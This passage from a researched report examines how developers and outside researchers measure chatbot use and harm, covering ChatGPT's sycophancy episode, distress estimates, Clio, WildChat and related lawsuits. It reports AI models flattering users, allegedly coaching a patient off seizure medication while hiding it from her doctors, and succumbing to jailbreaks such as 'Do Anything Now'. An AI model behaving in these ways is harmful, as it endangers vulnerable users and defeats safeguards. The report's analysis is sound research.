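But this fault was unusually easy to catch. It appeared suddenly, affected everyone, and was obvious from a single answer to anyone who remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. It also annoyed the kind of user who complains in public, whereas a user whom the chatbot has slowly persuaded that he is a genius has no reason to give its answers a thumbs down.

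The rollback suggests that a less obvious fault can remain in use. OpenAI replaced the version that users had complained about with one from late March, which apparently had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and the March version was one of them. It was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

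Warnings had come in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The *New York Times* eventually found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises, or how many would have happened with a less agreeable model. But they show that serious problems could go on for months without the kind of public outcry that ended the April update in a weekend.

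Delay matters because ChatGPT has so many users, about 500 million a week that spring according to OpenAI. If a fault seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm about 200 people in three days and about 8,500 in four months. That rate would be far too low for an ordinary A/B test to detect.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

By autumn OpenAI had started to look for warning signs in conversations, and on 27 October 2025 *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often three kinds occurred. The post gives only percentages, so the head counts below use Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly users.

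| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. The weekly total is between 1.2 million people, if the overlap is as large as possible, and just under three million, if there is none. The annual total could be many times larger if different people show these signs each week, but may be only a little larger if the same people do. OpenAI did not publish how many of the people were the same from week to week.

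The user and message columns also sometimes use different definitions. For suicide, the share of users includes only those with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides for classifying conversations, which it calls taxonomies. They describe the signs of each problem and give the features of good and bad replies. OpenAI asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's safety team then applied the method to a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

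When signs are this rare, detection errors can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. If the detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 others, it reports 700 people, or 0.07%. A detector that makes no false alarms but misses three cases in ten would report the same 0.07% if the true number were 1,000. The post does not include the detector's error rates, and without them nobody can tell these situations apart. Some mental health professionals interviewed by the *New York Times* thought that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two numbers are compatible, however, because the studies counted people with that tendency, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs of an emergency in a particular week.

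Without a comparison group, even accurate percentages would not show whether ChatGPT harms people's mental health. People may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis, and it may then make them worse, help them, or do neither. The 0.07% figure is consistent with all three. In terms of the harm formula, OpenAI had estimated how often a dangerous context arises, but not how its answers affected the people in it.

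The estimates also cover only one period. Adler objected that without earlier figures readers could not tell whether things had improved, and OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable. Even a falling percentage would have been ambiguous, because ChatGPT might have become better for people in distress, distressed people might have left, or millions of new users with ordinary questions might have diluted the rate.

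OpenAI estimated that an early October update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for both psychosis and mania and suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it did not publish the shares before or after the update, so a cut of 65% could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

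The company also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about which answers were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is partly a matter of judgment.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the gap in testing remained after the sycophancy affair. When OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5 to hundreds of millions of people, it had release tests for self-harm but none for emotional reliance or for psychosis and mania. It later built the missing tests, and the August model gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. The October model scored 98% and 93%. The cases were deliberately difficult, as in OpenAI's other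 standard safety tests, so the scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Critics wanted more regular information that was easier to check. Adler proposed public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. A Georgetown Law commentary (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates, and questioned how independent the clinicians were. More than seven months after the estimates appeared, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found that basic questions were still unanswered, including who turns to chatbots for psychological help and why. It attributed much of this to the companies' deliberate opacity.

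### The study with MIT

Outsiders had already taken part in one attempt to connect usage data with people's wellbeing. In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly studied emotional use of ChatGPT, particularly in Advanced Voice Mode, where users talk to the model aloud. One part of the study observed ordinary users and the other was an experiment.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the observational part. The researchers compared a random group of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. A language model searched more than three million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the model's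 labels. They also received 4,076 replies to a survey on how people saw ChatGPT.

Emotional use was heavily concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. An average over all users would hide this group. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations, which is some evidence that the automatic labels measured something real. However, that comparison covered only about 400 people, all of whom had chosen to answer a pop-up survey.

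The team recruited 2,539 people for the experiment, and 981 completed it. Participants used a specially prepared ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of nine groups, which combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

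By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of, for example, the holidays. After they adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, people in the two voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This advantage faded with heavier use, particularly for the neutral voice. The adjustment makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the voice groups spent more time with ChatGPT and part of the effect of the voice may have come through that extra time.

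The most widely reported finding was that the heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use. Participants with fewer social contacts at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so isolation may be partly a cause of heavy use as well as an effect. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change between people.

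Participants in the experiment also used ChatGPT far less than the people in the cases that later caused alarm. They averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Some of the people in the *New York Times* cases had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The experiment lasted a month, which may also be too short for dependence to develop, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge.

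The project had clear advantages as a model of shared access. OpenAI could set up versions of ChatGPT that the public could not get, MIT brought expertise in how people interact with computers, and participants agreed to let the team study their conversations alongside their questionnaire answers. The team registered the experiment's main questions in advance and published the instructions for its classifiers. But OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, and anyone who wants to reuse the classifiers has to supply the conversations to run them on.

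The research also had little immediate effect on ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that it should encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and three employees recalled that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company added break reminders only months later, after reports of severe cases. The papers had come out in March 2025, when Altman was receiving the strange emails.

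### What lawsuits have brought to light

Families have obtained the full history of a relative's conversations and know what happened to that person. Neither OpenAI's estimates nor the MIT study includes this combination. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Afterwards the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a weakness that tests using short exchanges could easily miss. In October it reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

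A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, shows how such records can be connected with medical evidence. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a complaint that draws on her conversations with GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. The complaint presents these conversations alongside the level of the drug in her body after death and the medical examiner's finding that epilepsy killed her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. No court has yet tested the allegations.

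The largest group of cases concerns what OpenAI knew before a crime. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 over violent content without telling the police, and she later opened another. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the closed account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. By November 2026 it faced 41 suits over the shooting.

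Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in asking the court to dismiss the lawsuits, said daily use had fallen from about 30 messages to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI also asked the judge to keep the complete history secret, arguing that publication might harm the police investigation. The province and the school district objected that this would hide over 29,000 messages. The report does not explain the difference between the two totals. OpenAI's figures may be correct, but the company chose which facts to disclose from a record that nobody else may read, so the public has to take them on trust.

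On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely rejected the request. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly, removing only a name and practical instructions for making weapons. They still had to negotiate what to black out in the exhibit containing the full logs. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner had separately ordered OpenAI to hand over records of the conversations for an investigation.

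Court evidence depends on companies keeping their records and disclosing them. In a New York copyright case, news publishers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search the chatbot's outputs, and they asked a judge to punish the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports the accusation, which is not a finding by the court.

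Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common a problem is. A case reaches court only if someone suffered serious harm, a relative found the conversations, and a lawyer thought the claim worth bringing. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, counts at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o by October 2026. More have followed. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three from that month, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two over alleged AI-induced psychosis. Dividing such counts by the number of users would not give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar cases never reached a lawyer. Lawsuits also don't record benefits, such as when ChatGPT talks someone out of suicide.

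### What OpenAI has published since

The later comparison by Williams and colleagues gave actual rates of bad answers, while the October 2025 post had given only percentage reductions.

Most of the other figures come from tests. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds from its predecessor's level, and that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. In independent work mentioned by Digital Trends, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These results are good reasons to think that the models have improved, but none of them provides newer figures for the shares of users in distress.

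OpenAI has also said that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In January 2026, The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reported that share using the company's data. These figures show why errors in medical answers would matter, but not how many errors there are or how many people act on them.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' summary, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a pause. The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the MIT study suggests that the heaviest users are the ones to worry about. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or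 ended the chat within five minutes. Many chats would have ended that soon anyway, so the company would have to withhold reminders from a random group and compare the results to find out whether they work.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers. Using more than a dozen test accounts, it found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how long alerts take to reach real families.

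## Developers' own studies of how their products are used

OpenAI's estimates of users in distress came from a search for particular warning signs. Developers also study ordinary use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on what people ask their chatbots to do. To protect privacy, they get these figures by having language models, rather than staff, read the conversations.

### How Clio works

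*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version of the method and explains why a company may know little about the conversations on its own servers. People give chatbots sensitive personal and business information. Reading their conversations all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and millions of messages arrive daily, far more than any team could read. Publishing the results may also reveal a company's customers to competitors.

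Clio turns many conversations into a list of topics with a count for each. An analyst writes a question to apply to every conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and a language model answers it in a sentence, under instructions to leave out private details. If a tenant gives Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, her name and address and asks for help with a letter to her landlord about mould, the answer might be "write a letter asking a landlord to deal with mould". Anthropic calls attributes such as the user's task *facets*. Some facets, such as the number of messages, can be computed with ordinary software instead of a language model.

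Another model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the embeddings using k-means, a standard method. It places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The tenant's request should end up near other letters to landlords, even if those tenants used different words.

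Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The minimum number of accounts prevents one person who wrote 200 letters from forming a group alone. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the sentences and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model then checks the summaries, and Clio removes any group whose summary contains private information. This includes details that point to a small group of people, such as a village of 100 or a business with 15 employees. Clio arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst can see that many people want help with letters to landlords, but not who they are or what they wrote.

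To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, and because the test covered only topics, it doesn't show that a model can judge whether a user was upset or whether an answer was good. To test privacy, the team ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

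### The trade between privacy and detail

Clio's privacy rules also hide rare events. If Clio reported only groups of at least 50 conversations, a problem that arose once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, too few for a separate group. In a billion conversations, the same problem would arise 10,000 times. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

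For safety work, a small number of authorised Anthropic staff can use Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final audit, and can trace results back to accounts. They found a network of automated accounts this way that was producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In October 2024, Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a computer, and staff then ran Clio to look for risks that tests had missed.

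Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for breaking its rules. The classifiers wrongly flagged conversations in which people asked for help with their CVs or discussed how well their Dungeons & Dragons characters fight. They flagged only 31% of one group of conversations in which users asked for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The unflagged conversations did not necessarily contain harmful answers, since Claude may have refused. Anthropic presented these as examples of what Clio can find, so they aren't a full account of how well its safeguards work.

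Summaries can still leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) put artificial medical conversations through their own copy of Clio and found that an outsider could extract medical histories from up to 65% of the conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, but it considers this kind of attack too difficult to be worthwhile. It had asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack a set of real Clio results, and they could not identify any users in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

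This dispute strengthens the companies' case against releasing raw logs. Researchers still disagree about whether summaries are safe even after several layers of protection, and publishing the conversations themselves would be much more dangerous. Even with names deleted, an age, a town and an unusual illness may be enough to identify someone. Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by mathematically limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is difficult to apply to written summaries.

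### What the published studies have found

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on a million conversations for their original paper, and Anthropic has since published the Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude and work. The newest edition came out in June (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included OpenAI researchers and outside economists, also used software to classify the conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations.

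| Study | Data | Left out | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million conversations on free and Pro accounts | Business plans; companies that build Claude into their own software | Web and mobile app development, over 10%; writing, research and education, 6% to 10% each |
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations, from a product launched in November 2022, studied up to July 2025 | Business accounts | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing, together nearly 80% |
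| Anthropic, June 2026 | A continuous sample that included April and May 2026 | Requests from other companies' software that do not go directly to Anthropic | Explanations, 17%; documents and reports, 15%; guidance, 11% |

The percentages in the last row cover what Claude produced in ordinary chats and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. They exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

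Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Use unrelated to work was growing faster than use for work, and adoption was growing faster in poorer countries. The early gap in use between men and women had narrowed greatly. Outsiders could have estimated these trends only roughly, from surveys.

Earlier editions of the Economic Index each relied on a sample from a single week. The June edition tracks use by the hour and shows how misleading a single week could be. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chats and Cowork sessions on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. In the harm formula, *n*(*c*), the number of times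 each context arises, can therefore change considerably between weekdays and weekends.

The results also differ between companies. Programming was the most common use in Anthropic's first study but made up a relatively small share of ChatGPT conversations. Part of the difference may come from when the studies were done and how each team defined its categories, but Claude also attracts many programmers. Neither company's figures represent chatbot use in general.

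Microsoft has also published such research. Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that sorted 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's search chatbot, into 25 categories. Google and Meta seem not to have published a comparable study of conversations.

Even for workers who use these chatbots, the logs may poorly reflect what AI does in their jobs. Voss (2026) reports in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* that the economist Bick and his co-authors compared workers' survey answers with published logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation between the tasks people said they used AI for and the tasks in the logs was only about 0.1, which means that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Voss also reports that the logs showed no use for directing an organisation's operations, a category that covers 43% of workers.

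The survey may be wrong, since people may misremember or exaggerate what they use AI for. But a log records a task without its setting. If a manager asks for help with an email while reorganising a department, a classifier will probably label the task as email writing. Anthropic's June report has a similar mismatch. Managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Leaving out business accounts could add to the problem, because large companies presumably do much of their AI work through them.

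### From medical questions to health

Suppose a developer reports that 5% of 100 million conversations in a week ask for medical advice. To find out whether those five million conversations improved or worsened anybody's health, a researcher would also need to know:

- how many different people asked, and how many had a real medical problem, as opposed to a nursing exam or a novel to finish;
- whether each answer was right for that person, given facts that he or she may not have mentioned;
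- how many people did something differently because of the answer;
- what they would have done without the chatbot, such as calling a doctor, searching the web or waiting;
- what happened to their health afterwards, and how serious it was.

A language model can estimate some of the first two items from the conversation, for example by guessing from the wording that a question is for an exam. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively establish a user's intentions or observe what people do afterward. The last three items are mostly not recorded in the log.

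The missing facts can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that two million people in that week are deciding whether to see a doctor, and that the chatbot changes the decision of one in ten. If 60% of these 200,000 changes are for the better, 120,000 people benefit and 80,000 are worse off. But missing a serious illness can do far more harm than an earlier appointment usually does good. If the average bad change does three times as much harm as the average good change does good, the total harm is twice the total benefit. The benefit would equal the harm only if the chatbot improved 75% of the decisions it changed. The developer's figure would be 5% in all of these cases.

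Anthropic has tried to estimate AI's effect on productivity from data on how people use Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the January 2026 edition of the company's Economic Index, which used a million consumer conversations and a million transcripts from software that connects to Claude. Anthropic had previously estimated that wide adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. The estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points when Anthropic allowed for the tasks at which Claude fails, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 when it also allowed for essential parts of a job that AI cannot speed up.

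Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its product look less valuable. But the size of the correction shows how much such a forecast depends on assumptions about what happens outside the conversation. Even the failure rates are Claude's estimates from transcripts, which can't show whether a program that looked correct at the end of a session broke the following week.

The June edition links usage data to a survey, which brings it closer to people's experience. Anthropic matched the answers of about 9,700 people with up to 20 randomly selected sessions from each person, using methods meant to protect their privacy. Most said AI made them faster (86%) and that they were learning more with it (68%). People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about its effects on their pay and job security. Anthropic says it cannot entirely rule out that enthusiasts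 simply delegate more, or that people lose skills while feeling they are learning.

The survey's respondents were also unusual. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions during the roughly three weeks it studied. That made the data on each person's habits more reliable, but it would also have excluded most people who had tried Claude, found it useless or harmful, and stopped.

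### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to measure, when to measure it and whether to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain the companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, the lead author of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, who now helps to run a public collection of real AI conversations. A company could publish accurate figures on recipes and essays without ever publishing how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Outsiders do not have the conversations, so they cannot rerun an analysis with different categories to see how much the results change.

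Anthropic has partly addressed this criticism. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analyses with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, and gave the researchers only the resulting categories and counts. Its contracts let it review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

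The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, though that study also relies on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study and found a correlation.

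The pilot also showed how much the results depend on the wording of a question. If a researcher asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic's staff normally refine their questions over several weeks, but outside partners could not do this because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the originals. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude, whose users tend to ask for different things. Anthropic removed all the results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

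Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives further reasons to be cautious about Clio's groups. Clio's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so a summary may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each conversation can go into only one group. Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use the size of these groups to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with a fixed set of categories that the model chooses from, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

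This advice limits what Clio can contribute to the harm formula. Clio is good at discovering unexpected uses of a chatbot, and with fixed categories it can estimate how common they are. It is much less reliable for measuring how often the chatbot fails its users, because that requires judging the chatbot's answers, and nobody outside the developer can check those judgments against the conversations.

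Anthropic withheld or edited some categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. These categories accounted for 3% to 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study, and it told the researchers why it had made each change. The precaution seems reasonable, but it means outsiders learn less about failures of the safeguards than about other kinds of use. The pilot also excluded business plans and companies that build Claude into their own products, so it could not cover products like the pharmacy chatbot.

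Anthropic chose partner groups that it already knew and trusted. This is understandable in an experiment, but a critic with no such relationship has no right to the same access. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. It has asked other researchers what they would like to study while it decides whether it can expand the programme.

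## What outsiders can observe without the developer's data

In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers chose the questions, but the company ran the analyses and kept the conversations. Other researchers work without a developer's data. Some run their own chatbot and publish what people type into it. Others ask users to donate conversations, put their own questions to the public product, or collect evidence of what happened to the people a system affected.

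### WildChat

In April 2023, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and three American universities put two chatbots online, one based on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account. In return, visitors had to agree to let the team collect their conversations, then confirm in a second window that it could publish them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full release, which contained 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, gathered over nearly 13 months. The team used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each address with a code, so other researchers can link conversations from the same address without learning what it is.

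The latest release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its name refers to 4.8 million conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, started with about 3.2 million, apparently because the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. They removed 677,000 that probably came from shared networks, which left 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses. The number of addresses only approximates the number of people, since someone who uses a phone and a laptop may count twice and a small office may count once.

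Anyone can read the conversations in WildChat and check an analysis against the original text, which Clio's users cannot do because they see only summaries. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over WildChat's first release to look for toxic content. They found that 10.5% of user messages were flagged by at least one classifier, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. They checked some of the messages on which the classifiers disagreed and found that most were toxic. A company that relied on either classifier alone would therefore have reported too low a figure.

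Zhao and colleagues also found people copying "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from the internet. One of these appeared 3,903 times, sent by 211 users, and 62% of the chatbot's replies to it contained flagged material. For a better-known jailbreak, Do Anything Now, the share was 16%. Toxic replies in general became much rarer after June 2023, which the researchers attribute mainly to an update by OpenAI.

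In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used the same collection to look for failures that users do not complain about. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations, and it marked 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign of a problem. If the labels are right, a company that waits for complaints and corrections will miss most of its chatbot's mistakes.

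The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves after a poor answer. But people also leave after a good answer, and 63% of the conversations were a single question and reply. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these single exchanges, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the single questions to newer models, which failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, largely because each exchange ended with the new model's reply, so no user could object.

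Hicke and Tomlinson's results from WildChat were much more favorable. They asked a language model whether the chatbot had completed the user's main task. For seven of nine kinds of task, the model judged that it had in more than 80% of occasional users' conversations. The two studies used different parts of WildChat and measured different things, since a chatbot can complete a task and still make a mistake. The judgments are also difficult. Two people who checked a sample for Hicke and Tomlinson agreed on only 62% of the conversations. Researchers who have the full text can dispute such labels, which they cannot do with a company's summary, but they still can't tell from the text whether users got what they needed.

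### Why WildChat's users are unusual

Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, and people passed the link around on Reddit. The researchers therefore expected people from the software world to be overrepresented among the users. They also suspected that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own name.

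Hicke and Tomlinson were able to measure the difference because Microsoft let them use private logs from Bing Copilot, its search chatbot. They compared WildChat with the records of nearly 12,000 Copilot users from 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, the subjects looked like this:

| Subject | Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
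| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. Some of the "users" were probably programs that someone had connected to the free chatbot. Later parts of the collection contain huge bursts of prompts written to identical templates, for example to translate one text after another, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

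Copilot's users are not typical either, since the product grew out of a search engine and the study covered only its English version. But the comparison required a company's logs. A researcher could try to correct WildChat by using the shares that developers publish to give less weight to programming and more to travel. That would bring the mix of subjects closer to normal, but it would not make WildChat users who ask about medicines resemble the average person who does.

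### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The other large public collection is LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its conversations come from a demonstration of Vicuna, an openly available model, and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. It includes 25 models, while WildChat includes only OpenAI's, but it offers less information about its users. The figures below are from Zhao and colleagues, who compared the two collections.

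| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Estimated users | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier | 6.05% | 3.08% (from a sample) |

The flagged share is about twice as high in WildChat as in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although both collections record real people talking to chatbots. Their subjects also differ. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both collections, found a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat. Visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena often come to test the models, which is partly why Potts and Sudhof preferred WildChat. A trick question about chemistry is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of how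 often people need help with chemistry.

### Donated conversations

Users can also give researchers conversations they have already had with an ordinary product and describe how they went. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues built a browser extension for this purpose (*MonitrLLM*, 2026). After a conversation with ChatGPT, users paste in a link to it and fill in a short form about what they wanted, how it went and how satisfying it was. In a two-week trial, 26 American students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which were usable.

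The students gave an average satisfaction score of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed to do what the students wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. A company that counts long conversations as a sign of interest may therefore be counting people who are struggling to get an answer.

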